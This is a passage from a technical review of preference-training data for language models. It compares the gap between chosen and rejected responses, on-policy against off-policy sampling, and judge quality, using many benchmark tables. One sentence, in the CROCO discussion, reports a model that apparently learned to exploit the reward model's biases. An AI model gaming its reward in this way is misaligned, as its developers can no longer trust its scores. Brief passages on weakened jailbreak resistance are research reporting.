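Geng and colleagues also proved a version of their claim for logistic regression, a much simpler model than a language model. Each input is a list of $d$ random numbers, and the right answer is 1 or 0, depending on which side of a flat boundary the input lies. An arrow $\theta^*$ at right angles to the boundary represents the correct rule. The student $\theta_0$, the better teacher $\theta_c$ and the worse teacher $\theta_r$ are also arrows, and each model's error rate is the angle between its arrow and $\theta^*$, divided by 180°.

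The teachers' answers take the place of the two responses:

1. For each input, the better teacher's answer is the chosen response and the worse teacher's answer is the rejected one. Some of these labels are wrong, because the worse teacher is sometimes right when the better one is not.
2. If the teachers agree, the upward and downward pushes cancel and the student learns nothing from the pair.
3. If they disagree, the update pushes the student toward the better teacher's answer.
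4. Averaged over all inputs, the push is proportional to the difference between the two teachers' arrows, each scaled to length 1.

The better teacher's arrow lies closer to the correct one, so the difference always points partly in the correct direction. It may also point sideways, and this can help or hurt the student. Write $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for the cosines of the three models' angles to the correct arrow. Training improves the student, at least at first, if

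$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0\, s > 0.$$

The first term is the useful signal, which grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student improves. In the second term, $s$ measures how closely the sideways part of the difference lines up with the student's error. If the two line up closely, training makes that error worse.

A two-dimensional example shows both outcomes. Suppose the correct arrow points straight up and the student leans 36° to the left, so it is right 80% of the time. The better teacher leans 54° (70% right) and the worse one 72° (60% right). Copying either teacher would make the student worse. Each teacher can lean left or right, which gives four cases:

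| Better teacher leans | Worse teacher leans | Correct labels where they disagree | Student after short training | Student after endless training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 100% | 82.5% | 85% |
| Right | Right | 100% | 80.4% | 85% |
| Right | Left | 57% | 97.9% | 55% |
| Left | Right | 57% | 71.5% | 55% |

(Short training here means adding 0.3 times the difference between the teachers to a student arrow of length 1.)

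In the first case, both teachers make the student's mistake in a worse form. The difference between them points up and to the right, so it corrects the mistake. In the third case, 43% of the informative labels are wrong, yet the student improves more than in any other case because the wrong labels happen to push it away from its error. The fourth case has the same label accuracy, but the student gets worse. So in this model, the effect of wrong labels depends on whether they reinforce mistakes the student already makes. Training also has to stop in time, because in the third case the student eventually swings past the correct arrow and ends up worse than it started.

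Three of the four cases help at first. With more dimensions, a teacher can be wrong in many more directions, and a randomly chosen error is nearly at right angles to the student's, so the harmful term tends to be small. For the accuracies in the example, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

The theorem assumes that the teachers' errors are random, which is a weak point when applying it to language models because real models train on much of the same text and share many errors. Errors that both teachers share cancel out of the difference. The harmful errors are those that the better teacher shares with the student but the worse teacher lacks, and the theorem gives no way to predict how common they are. The theorem also leaves out DPO's pull toward the reference model and has no equivalent of the plateau at 0.55.

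### Later tests on reasoning and search

Two studies from 2026 tried the method on tasks with checkable answers. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, on mathematics problems. They used pairs from two weak models, with the s1-7B response chosen and the s1-3B response rejected. These pairs improved Nemotron about as much as pairs from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1 in which a checker had confirmed that the chosen answer was right and the rejected one wrong. SFT on the s1-7B responses made Nemotron worse.

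Lee and colleagues then kept using s1-3B to generate the rejected responses and used stronger and stronger models to generate the chosen ones. Scores on mathematics hardly changed, while scores on science and programming rose steadily. They credit the wider gap between the two responses, but the chosen responses were also getting better, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

The gap between two generators is an average, and individual pairs vary widely around it. The same team had a language model rate every response for qualities such as whether each reasoning step follows from the last. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences in rating worked about as well as training on all 16,500.

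One of their results fits the hypothesis less easily. Pairs in which a wrong answer was chosen over a right one still raised the mathematics score by at least 0.8 points. The reasoning in the chosen response may have been better despite its wrong answer, but nobody selected the pairs for that.

*From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the size rule to 7,473 school mathematics problems. All the generators were weaker than the student, Qwen3-8B, which averaged 72.5 on four reasoning benchmarks before training. Training on pairs from Llama 3.2 raised the average to 73.3, pairs from smaller Qwen3 models raised it to 74.7, and pairs from small versions of DeepSeek-R1 raised it to 77.2. Tülu 3 also improved, and the three sources ranked in the same order.

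They also checked the labels against the known answers. In about four-fifths of the pairs, both responses were right or both were wrong, so this check couldn't show which was better. In the rest, the size rule picked the right response only about two-thirds of the time. The student improved even though about a third of the checkable labels were wrong, which is consistent with the theorem.

In a second set of runs, the student learned to answer questions with a search tool, and the two sets of pairs changed its behavior in very different ways. Before training, it verified information in 57% of cases and adapted its search in 24%. Pairs from Search-R1, a family of models built for searching, changed these figures to 5% and 89%, while pairs from Qwen3 changed them to 76% and 15%. Both sets improved the average score. A single number for the gap in quality does not capture such differences, and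 a model can learn quite different habits from two datasets with the same gap.

This may be why pooling the data worked poorly. Training on all three sets of reasoning pairs together gave a score of 74.9, lower than training on the DeepSeek-R1 pairs alone. When Sun and colleagues trained on each set separately and merged the resulting changes to the student's weights, the score reached 79.3.

### Gaps that hurt the student

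Training on two of the 21 Qwen pairings, 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B, made the Tülu student worse. In both runs, Geng and colleagues saw the probabilities of the chosen and the rejected responses fall. *Unintentional Unalignment* uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the chosen response's probability during otherwise successful preference training. DPO's loss allows this as long as the rejected response's probability falls faster.

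The probability that the two responses lose goes to other responses. *Unintentional Unalignment* calls this shift benign when those responses are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. Geng and colleagues suspect something like the catastrophic form here. Models with 14 billion parameters or more write much better responses than the student, so DPO may have trained the student out of good behavior by making both responses less likely.

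There are at least two reasons why pairs of strong responses might be prone to this:

- **Similarity.** *DPO-Shift* (2025) identifies similarity in meaning between the two responses as an important cause of displacement, which also appears on test data that the model never trained on. If two responses resemble each other, a network can't easily make one less likely without affecting the other. Two strong models from the same family probably write similar answers.
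- **Close contests.** Kim and colleagues connect displacement with their result that a response gains probability only while it wins more often than the model predicts. A response that wins just over half of its comparisons will reach that limit early in training.

Neither explanation is complete. The 32B over 14B pairing also uses two strong, related models, but it did not lower the student's score below where it started. Geng and colleagues did not test whether preventing the fall in probability would have prevented the damage.

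The preferred response can also come from the model that is worse on something the developer cares about. Training on pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B lowered the Tülu student's average resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) from 90.1 to 74.7. The original Tülu 3 data also lowered it, to 79.1. Qwen 3B is easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B (57.6 against 71.1), so the size rule preferred the worse model on this measure. Pairs from Llama 3B and 1B, where the larger model is more resistant, lowered the student's score only to 82.0.

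Other failures are harder to explain. Sun and colleagues found that pairs from ZeroSearch, a family of search models trained against a simulated search engine, lowered the student's score on a question-answering benchmark by 1.3 points. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), several fixed generator pairs gave consistently poor results.

### The idea at work in Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI built the preference data for Olmo 3, its family of fully open models, around the difference between the two responses. It had first tried to update the Olmo 2 pipeline with newer generators and a newer judge, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1. The table shows the results for a development model with 7 billion parameters. The average covers nine benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2.

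| Preference data | Average | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 51.9 | 23.8 |
| Olmo 2 data | 55.5 | 35.2 |
| Newer generators and judge | 55.4 | 47.5 |
| The same, with weak models always among the generators | 56.3 | 44.4 |
| The same, with the worst response always rejected | 57.4 | 47.0 |
| Size-rule pairs only | 57.6 | 46.1 |
| Size-rule pairs and judged pairs | 60.4 | 49.8 |

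In *Olmo 3*, using better generators and a better judge together did not raise the average score. *Olmo 3* attributes this to nearly all the new generators being good, so that the two responses in a pair no longer differed enough. Deliberately making the rejected responses worse added 2.0 points. This is strong evidence that the difference between the responses matters, because the changes targeted the rejected response and did not alter the judge.

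AlpacaEval 2 shows the opposite pattern. The newer generators and judge raised that score by 12.3 points, and widening the gap afterwards did not raise it further. A team that looked only at AlpacaEval 2, where Pan and colleagues found their largest effects, would have concluded that better responses mattered more than the gap.

The size-rule pairs matched responses from Qwen3 32B with responses from Qwen3 0.6B, without a judge, and did as well as the best judged pairs. Size-rule pairs were better for mathematics (79.1 against 72.6 on MATH), and judged pairs were better for following precise instructions (82.3 against 78.6 on IFEval). The combination of the two kinds of data kept both advantages, scoring 80.0 on MATH and 83.0 on IFEval. Much of its lead in the average comes from one reasoning benchmark, BigBench-Hard, where it scored 66.9 and neither kind of data alone reached 54. Without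 that benchmark, its lead over the size-rule pairs falls from 2.8 points to 1.0.

Adding more size-rule pairs did not always help. Scores on AlpacaEval 2 and a logic benchmark peaked at around 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on a mathematics competition benchmark were still rising at that point. The team therefore treated dataset size as a setting to tune, which fits the theorem's prediction that training can go on too long.

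For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length before answering, the team used only size-rule pairs, partly because few open reasoning models were available for a varied pool of generators. The student averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. SFT on the chosen responses from Qwen3 32B lowered this to 64.5, while DPO with Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected generator raised it to 72.9. The pattern matches the earlier experiments, but here the chosen responses came from a model much stronger than the student, since Qwen3 32B scores 83.2 on the same benchmarks. The result shows that adding a rejected response can make a chosen response useful when SFT on it no longer helps, but it does not test whether weak chosen responses are enough.

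The gain also lasted through the next stage of training, reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.1 after reinforcement learning that started from the DPO version and 71.9 after reinforcement learning that started from the SFT version, with one run of each.

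## The view that responses should come from the model being trained

The size-rule pairs that improved Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 contained no text by either model. Tajwar and colleagues think a label usually helps more on a response written by the model being trained. A team that agrees would spend its budget on sampling from its own model and scoring the samples, and would not need a stronger generator. But it would have to repeat much of the work for every new model, because one model's on-policy data is off-policy for the next.

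### Why a model's own responses might teach it more

If a response is very unlikely to begin with, even a large relative change in its probability makes almost no difference to what users see.

Suppose a model gives five kinds of answer to a prompt. It often writes good, mediocre and wrong answers, and almost never the excellent and terrible ones typical of other models. Training on a pair triples the probability of the chosen kind, divides that of the rejected kind by three, and then rescales all five probabilities to sum to 1.

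| Kind of answer | Before | After "good over wrong" | After "excellent over terrible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 20.0% | 49.9% | 20.0% |
| Mediocre | 50.0% | 41.6% | 49.9% |
| Wrong | 29.8% | 8.3% | 29.8% |
| Excellent | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Terrible | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.03% |

Both labels are correct, and at $\beta = 0.1$ both pairs lower the DPO loss by the same amount, from 0.69 to 0.59. But the off-policy pair leaves the model's behavior almost unchanged. Raising excellent answers to 42% would take six steps of this size, and by then the model would have moved far from its reference.

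The example uses kinds of answers because any particular long text is extremely unlikely, even for the model that wrote it. If a model gives each of 300 tokens (words or parts of words) a probability of 0.7, the probability of the whole text is below 1 in $10^{46}$. The argument therefore depends on how training spreads to similar responses, as it did to the paraphrases that Kim and colleagues tested. If a model can learn a habit, such as checking its arithmetic, from an outside response and use it in its own answers, an off-policy pair can help much more than the table suggests. The gains that Geng and colleagues got from other models' responses probably came about this way.

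On-policy rejected responses also contain the mistakes that the model actually makes. As those mistakes become rarer, new samples show the model's current mistakes, which a fixed dataset can't do.

In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model assigned to its own responses and to responses from a dataset, using two of each for 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They tested three models, each before training and after one round of either off-policy or on-policy DPO. The model's own response was more probable in 84.3% to 96.5% of comparisons. Length may explain some of this, since the total probability of a text falls with every added word.

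### Online and offline training

Tajwar and colleagues began with artificial tasks in which they knew the true reward. In one task, shorter responses were always better, so the starting model rarely wrote the best responses. In another, the best length was the average length in the data, which the model already produced often. They trained with PPO and varied how many responses the model wrote before the next refresh, so some runs learned from fresher samples than others.

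Fresher samples led to faster learning and better results when the best responses were rare, but freshness made little difference when the best responses were common. Shortening 95% of the responses in the preference data, so that the data no longer resembled the model's own output, increased the advantage of fresh samples. Fresh samples also did better in a more realistic test with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and a reward model of human preferences.

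The team then compared ordinary DPO with an on-policy version that kept sampling new responses and ranking them with a reward model. The on-policy version learned faster and ended up better on the tasks where the best responses were rare, and the two did about equally well on the other task. The on-policy version achieved this even though its labels came from a reward model trained on the preference data, while ordinary DPO used the same data directly.

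On-policy responses can come from a slightly earlier version of the model being trained. PPO did about as well with eight updates on each batch as with one.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, controlled the labels more strictly. They used four public datasets, covering summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations, and trained with IPO, a relative of DPO that uses a squared-error loss. The experiment worked as follows:

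1. A "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters relabelled all the existing pairs. Its judgments counted as the truth.
2. Offline training used these pairs directly, with a 770-million-parameter language model.
3. For online training, a smaller preference model first learned from the same golden labels. The language model then kept writing new pairs of responses, and the smaller preference model labelled them.
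4. The golden model compared the results of both methods with a fixed opponent on 2,048 prompts.

Online training outperformed offline training on all four datasets. It reached a higher peak and generally did better at the same distance from the SFT model, with the largest lead on summarization and helpfulness. The researchers tried many settings for offline training and only one for online training, so tuning doesn't explain the difference.

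Label accuracy doesn't explain the advantage of training on the model's own responses either. Every offline label was correct by the golden standard, while the smaller preference model agreed with that standard on only about 70% to 90% of its own training pairs and became less accurate as the language model moved away from the original data. In this setup, the language model improved more with less accurate labels on its own responses than with perfect labels on other responses.

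Online training also covers a wider range of responses. To test whether this explains its advantage, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and trained on them as a fixed dataset. Replaying the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run exactly. In random order, the same labelled pairs did little better than the original offline data. The shuffled data came close to online training only on Chatbot Arena. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which suggests that a label helps most when the model still writes that kind of response. A dataset sampled once from the SFT model can provide such labels only at the start of training. Even so, Tang and colleagues found that using responses close to the SFT model's own was one reliable way to improve offline training.

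They also found that learning to rank responses is different from learning to write them. After offline training, the language model ranked 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly. After online training, it ranked fewer than half correctly but wrote better responses.

Constant resampling has not always worked in later studies. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) trained EuroLLM, a multilingual model with 9 billion parameters, on its own responses, using either a fixed set of pairs or pairs resampled during training. The fixed set raised the model's average score on Danish tasks by about 0.6 points, while resampling left it within 0.2 points of where it started. The researchers suspect that the model learned to exploit the biases of the reward model that judged the new responses. The comparison was uneven because the fixed pairs came from 64 responses per prompt and the resampled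 pairs from 16.

### Comparisons with one judge for both sources

Most developers choose between two fixed datasets, one with their own model's responses and one with other models' responses. The Tülu 3 team made this comparison while building its preference data and found that adding responses from its own SFT model raised the average benchmark score compared with a fully off-policy dataset. GPT-4o rated the responses in both versions, but adding the new responses changed more than their source. It could also have changed the absolute quality of the responses and the quality gap between chosen and rejected ones.

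In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) controlled more variables. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models with DPO, using the same number of pairs from each source and labelling both sets with the same reward model. The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback or from HelpSteer2, another public dataset. For the on-policy pairs, the starting model wrote several responses to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed the pair. They also trained on an equal mixture of both kinds. The table shows length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2.

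| Starting model | Dataset | Before | Off-policy | On-policy | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | UltraFeedback | 8.5 | 14.2 | 15.2 | 20.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | HelpSteer2 | 8.5 | 14.7 | 15.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | UltraFeedback | 24.4 | 27.9 | 27.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | HelpSteer2 | 24.4 | 24.8 | 25.1 | 29.1 |

The scores for the two sources never differ by more than one point, even though picking the best and worst of several samples should have given the on-policy pairs an advantage.

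The differences on individual tasks were larger than the difference in overall scores. For Llama 3.1, on-policy data was better by 7.0 points on coding prompts and 5.7 on mathematics, but worse by 2.9 on creative writing and 3.3 on personal recommendations. On-policy data therefore seems to help most when an answer is clearly right or wrong. One possible reason is that a model's attempts at a mathematics problem include both successes and failures, so a pair can show exactly what to change. Its attempts at a story may be similar to each other, while other models' stories offer more variety. These category results are less certain than the overall scores, because AlpacaEval 2 has only 805 prompts across all categories and a language model judges even the mathematics answers.

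The equal mixture was best in all four rows and had the highest average on eight other benchmarks. Li and Khashabi report an average gain over the single sources of 6.03 points on AlpacaEval 2, but that figure matches the average for the Tülu model alone, and the gain for Llama 3.1 was 3.0. Equal shares also beat the other ratios they tried on UltraFeedback. The best ratio may well differ elsewhere. Pan and colleagues got about the same benefit from 10% on-policy pairs as from 20%, and AIR also tests mixing ratios. In these mixtures, both responses in a pair come from the same source. Training can collapse if every chosen response is off-policy and every rejected one is on-policy.

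Li and Khashabi tested whether greater variety explained the mixture's success by trying to get more varied responses from Llama 3.1 itself. Asking it for different answers lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score to 21.4, below the model's starting score. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes word choices more random, lowered the score from 26.9 at a temperature of 1 to 26.2 at 3. The reward model also gave the more varied responses lower scores.

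The same measurements suggest that the mixture benefited from better responses. Its average reward was −3.4, compared with −9.4 for on-policy responses at a temperature of 1. Li and Khashabi then selected different parts of UltraFeedback for training Llama 3.1. Choosing the pairs with the highest total reward worked better than choosing those that the model found most probable, except when they kept half of the data. Keeping only the best 40% of UltraFeedback also improved the mixture further. For responses written by other models, then, quality seems to be a better guide than similarity to the model's own output. (Selecting by total probability also favors short responses, which may have put that method at a disadvantage.)

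### When the best source changes during training

In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun and colleagues argue that the best source of responses depends on the stage a model has reached. They trained three models for two rounds of DPO, with every combination of on-policy and off-policy data. The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback. For the on-policy pairs, the current model wrote two responses to each of the same prompts. The preference model PairRM labelled both sets, with no further selection.

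The table shows the gain on AlpacaEval 2 from the next round. The last column shows how often PairRM preferred the model's own responses to those in UltraFeedback before that round.

| Model | Training so far | Score | Gain, off-policy | Gain, on-policy | Own response preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | None | 24.6 | +3.1 | +9.5 | 62% |
| | Off-policy | 27.7 | +0.1 | +12.8 | 66% |
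| | On-policy | 34.0 | +2.3 | +10.5 | 69% |
| Zephyr 7B SFT | None | 8.1 | +12.7 | +5.6 | 40% |
| | Off-policy | 20.8 | +3.0 | +12.5 | 66% |
| | On-policy | 13.7 | +8.5 | +5.5 | 58% |
| Phi-2 2.7B | None | 5.8 | +0.2 | −1.6 | 23% |
| | Off-policy | 6.0 | +0.5 | −1.1 | 25% |
| | On-policy | 4.2 | +1.5 | +1.3 | 23% |

On-policy data was always better for Llama 3 and always worse for Phi-2, though the difference was often small. Zephyr gained more from off-policy data at first and more from on-policy data afterwards. Training it on off-policy data and then on-policy data took it to 33.3, while the reverse order took it to 22.2.

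Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the model has learned little about the judge's preferences and seldom writes good responses, so it needs varied examples from other sources. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it already writes good responses fairly often and benefits more from high-quality data, which can now include its own responses.

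They also propose a test for telling the stages apart. PairRM compares the model's responses with those in the off-policy dataset, and training switches to on-policy data once the model's responses win more than half of the comparisons. On 2,000 prompts, the test takes about 3% as much computation as one pass of DPO training.

The theory behind the test starts from an ideal model whose probabilities match the judge's preferences exactly, so better responses are always more probable. Sun and colleagues want training responses to come from whichever source is closer to this ideal. They assume that each source assigns higher probability to its own responses than to the other's, which is why they collected the figures of 84.3% to 96.5%. Under that assumption, the closer source is the one whose responses the judge prefers more often.

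The test correctly predicted the better source in eight of the nine rows. The exception is Zephyr after on-policy training, where PairRM ranked Zephyr's responses higher 58% of the time but off-policy data still helped more. The test's predictions also held in six further comparisons with Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Pythia 6.9B, although several of the differences were smaller than one point.

The test failed badly once with SLiC-HF, another method for training on preference pairs. After a round of off-policy training, the test indicated that Llama 3 should be trained on on-policy data next, but the model's score fell from 28.9 to 12.7 after that second round. Off-policy training followed by on-policy training had worked well with DPO.

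The test measures whose responses are better, so its success doesn't show that there are two stages. A team that cared only about response quality would follow almost the same rule, switching to its own model's responses once they were better than the available alternatives. Llama 3 was already better than many of the generators behind UltraFeedback, while Phi-2 was much worse than most of them.

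The evidence on variety also has another possible explanation. Sun and colleagues measure variety by the difference in log-probability between the two responses in a pair. The responses in UltraFeedback pairs differ more on this measure than those in pairs from one model, but they also come from models of very different ability. They probably have a larger quality gap too, which could explain the pairs' advantage early in training, as Geng and colleagues would expect.

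### Whether the source matters apart from quality

Several of these comparisons change the quality of the responses along with their source. *CROCO* still concludes that the source, not the quality, explains why off-policy data did worse in its experiments. Zhang and colleagues translated 20,000 English prompts into six other languages and had EuroLLM write 64 responses to each prompt in each language. They scored the responses with a reward model. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and the response whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the average for that prompt became the rejected one. They then repeated the procedure with responses from Aya, a 3-billion-parameter model, using the same reward model, and trained EuroLLM on the new pairs.

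Averaging the gains across the seven languages gives the following picture:

| Training | On-policy | Off-policy |
|---|---|---|
| One language at a time | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| All languages together | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| One language at a time, without Italian | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| All languages together, without Italian | +0.7 | +0.3 |

On-policy data did better on average, but the differences are small and depend heavily on Italian. In the single-language runs, most of the advantage comes from EuroLLM's score on one Italian multiple-choice exam, which rose from 52.6 to 62.0. In the runs with all languages together, the advantage is larger when Italian is left out.

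The evidence doesn't rule out lower response quality as the cause of the weaker off-policy results. Zhang and colleagues say that the effect appears regardless of which model supplies the off-policy data, but they report only one off-policy combination, Aya's responses for training EuroLLM. Aya is the smaller model, and its responses had lower average rewards in every language. Its 64 answers to a prompt were also probably more alike, because they were sampled at a temperature of 0.1, compared with 0.7 for EuroLLM. That would have left a smaller gap between chosen and rejected responses. Either lower quality or a smaller gap could explain the weaker results as well as the source of the responses could.

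Tang and colleagues provide better evidence because they made the off-policy responses better instead of worse. They took the final model from online training, which had a very high win rate, and had it write two new responses to every prompt. The golden model labelled these pairs, so the labels were correct by the standard used in the final evaluation. Despite the high quality of the responses and the correct labels, offline training on these pairs improved the SFT model only slightly, and its win rate stayed low.

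The result is hard to reconcile with the view that the quality of the chosen response decides the outcome. But it doesn't prove that the source was the problem, because two responses from one well-trained model may be almost equally good, and Tang and colleagues did not control the difference in quality.

Sun and colleagues came closest to separating source from quality, with a third dataset for Zephyr. Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote two responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and PairRM labelled them. These pairs were off-policy for Zephyr but resembled on-policy pairs in that one model had written both responses. GPT-4 Turbo preferred a random Llama 3 response to the chosen UltraFeedback response 58.8% of the time, after correction for length. Zephyr's gains on AlpacaEval 2 were:

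| Zephyr's training so far | UltraFeedback pairs | Llama 3's responses | Zephyr's own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +12.7 | +5.4 | +5.6 |
| UltraFeedback pairs | +3.0 | +8.6 | +12.5 |

Before any preference training, Zephyr scored 8.1 on the benchmark and Llama 3 scored 24.6. Zephyr's own responses were therefore probably much worse, yet it learned as much from them as from Llama 3's. After a round of training on UltraFeedback, Zephyr scored 20.8, still below Llama 3, and learned more from its own responses than from Llama 3's. Higher quality can't easily explain either result, so both suggest that on-policy data has a benefit apart from quality.

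The advantage in the second row depends on AlpacaEval 2's length correction. With the correction, Zephyr reached 33.3 after training on its own responses and 29.3 after training on Llama 3's. Without it, the win rates were 36.9% and 37.0%. A more decisive experiment would match outside responses to the model's own by length, quality and gap for every prompt, and use one judge to label both sets.

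## The view that accurate judgments matter more than the responses

A model that trains on its own responses still needs a judge to identify the good ones. Ivison and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the quality of these judgments affects the trained model more than the quality of the responses does. A team that agrees would keep its cheap generators and spend money on a better judge or clearer scoring instructions.

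### How labels reach the model through a reward model

The argument applies most naturally to training with a reward model, where the labels affect the language model only through the scores given to its own responses.

Suppose a pair consists of two poor answers to a tax question, one that explains a real rule badly and one that invents a rule. SFT on the better answer would teach the language model to write poor answers. A reward model can learn from the same pair that invented rules deserve low scores, and can later apply this to much better answers. If the label is wrong, the reward model may learn to favor invented rules, and the language model then earns higher scores for inventing them in answers to other questions.

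*Rufus-Air* (2026) is a recent example of this route. Its last training stage used 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences, but none of the dataset's responses or labels. An openly available reward model scored the language model's own responses, so the labels that mattered were those used to train the reward model.

The responses in the pairs could still matter indirectly, because a reward model trained only on comparisons between poor answers may be bad at telling good ones apart.

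### A comparison of 14 datasets

Ivison and colleagues trained Tülu 2 13B, an SFT model built on Llama 2, with DPO on 14 public preference datasets (counting two versions of UltraFeedback). The table shows the average over six benchmark categories.

| Preference data | Source | Pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, separate scores averaged | Synthetic | 60,908 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback, one overall score | Synthetic | 60,908 | 60.3 |
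| Nectar | Synthetic | 180,099 | 59.2 |
| HH-RLHF | Human | 158,530 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | Human | 9,270 | 58.0 |
| StackExchange | Web | 500,000 | 57.8 |
| Capybara | Synthetic | 7,563 | 57.2 |
| Orca | Synthetic | 12,859 | 57.2 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 labels | Synthetic | 19,465 | 56.9 |
| PRM800k | Human | 6,949 | 56.9 |
| SHP-2 | Web | 500,000 | 56.9 |
| None (after SFT) | – | – | 56.8 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | Human | 9,686 | 56.2 |
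| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Human | 20,465 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Human | 34,269 | 51.5 |

Dataset size explains little of the difference in gains. The two web datasets have half a million pairs each but added at most one point, while HelpSteer added 1.2 points with fewer than 10,000 pairs. Ivison and colleagues point to how the responses were judged. In HelpSteer and the better version of UltraFeedback, judges scored several qualities separately, and the average of those scores determined which response in a pair was preferred.

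The two versions of UltraFeedback come closest to isolating the effect of the judgments, because they share their prompts and candidate responses. Averaging separate scores instead of using one overall score added 0.7 points. Reasoning improved by 2.1 points, and truthfulness and instruction-following by 1.7 each. As with any change in the judging, part of the gain may come from the chosen responses being better.

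Chatbot Arena shows how much harm judges with unsuitable preferences might do. Training on the 2024 data lowered the model's safety score from 91.8 to 58.1, while the other five categories together barely changed. Ivison and colleagues suspect that the site's volunteers generally prefer more toxic answers. If so, the labels may record the volunteers' preferences accurately and still be wrong for a developer who wants a safe model.

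PRM800k fits this view less well. Each of its pairs contains two solutions to a mathematics problem, one with the correct answer and one with an incorrect answer, so its labels should be among the most accurate. Training on it raised the reasoning score by 1.9 points but the average by only 0.1. This is probably because the dataset is small and covers a single subject, but it still shows that accurate labels are not enough to make a good general dataset.

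### Strong, middling and weak generators

The conclusion that judgments matter more than responses rests mainly on a smaller experiment with UltraFeedback:

1. Ivison and colleagues sorted the generators into strong, middle and weak groups by the average score GPT-4 had given their responses.
2. For each group, they kept only the responses that its models had written.
3. The highest-scoring remaining response to each prompt became the chosen one, and a random lower-scoring one became the rejected one.
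4. They trained Tülu 2 13B with DPO on 10,000 prompts from each group.

| Generators | Truthfulness | Instruction-following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 56.6 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| Strong | 58.9 | 47.6 | 57.3 |
| Middle | 60.6 | 48.2 | 58.1 |
| Weak | 60.5 | 46.2 | 57.5 |

Responses from stronger models did not produce a better trained model, so Ivison and colleagues infer that GPT-4's choices between responses matter more than the strength of the models that wrote them.

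The experiment does not fully support this inference because it never varied the labels. GPT-4 judged all three subsets, so the results can show that the strength of the generators had little effect, but not that the labels had a large one. There was also little room for differences between the subsets to appear, because they improved the model by only 0.5 to 1.3 points, compared with 4.2 for the full dataset.

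The flat result also fits the view that a quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses is enough. The weak group's responses were worse than the strong group's, but each group still produced a better and a worse response to every prompt. The size of the gap probably differed between the groups too. If the strong models wrote answers similar in quality to one another, as the newer generators did in the early Olmo 3 experiments, a narrower gap could have cancelled the benefit of higher-quality chosen responses.

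Another set of runs in the same study gives this explanation some support. Ivison and colleagues divided UltraFeedback by the source of its prompts, leaving strong and weak generators mixed together, which should widen the gap. About 10,000 prompts from UltraChat gave an average of 58.6, and 10,000 from Evol-Instruct gave 58.1, both at least as good as the best group of similar generators. However, the prompts also differed between these runs, and the choice of prompts clearly matters, since 20,939 prompts from Flan V2 gave 58.9 and 19,948 from ShareGPT gave only 57.9.

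The result is harder to reconcile with the view that the quality of the chosen response determines the outcome. If Pan and colleagues are right, the strong group should have done better unless something else hurt its performance.

### The same datasets under DPO and PPO

The subset experiment used DPO, so it could not test the argument about reward models. Ivison and colleagues came closer by training the same model on five datasets with both DPO and PPO, cutting the larger datasets to the size of UltraFeedback.

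| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 |

The datasets rank in the same order under both methods, and the best beats the worst by 6.3 points each time. This is probably the study's best evidence that judgments matter. Under PPO, UltraFeedback's advantage can't have come from imitating its responses, so it must have come through the reward model's scores or from the prompts, which each PPO run also took from its dataset.

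The damage from Chatbot Arena carried over too. Safety fell from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO.

PPO had a small overall advantage, but the differences in individual categories were larger. It was ahead by 2.9 points on coding, 2.3 on safety and 1.3 on reasoning, and behind by 2.5 on truthfulness. PPO-trained models were far more likely to write out their reasoning when answering mathematics questions, which may account for some of the gain there.

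### Whether a more accurate reward model trains a better language model

If accurate judgments matter most, a more accurate reward model should produce a better language model. Ivison and colleagues tried to improve their reward model by training it on a mixture of six datasets with about 260,000 pairs and by increasing its size from 13 to 70 billion parameters. They then used each version to train Tülu 2 13B with PPO on UltraFeedback prompts. RewardBench measures how often a reward model prefers the response known to be better in a pair.

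| Reward model | RewardBench | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
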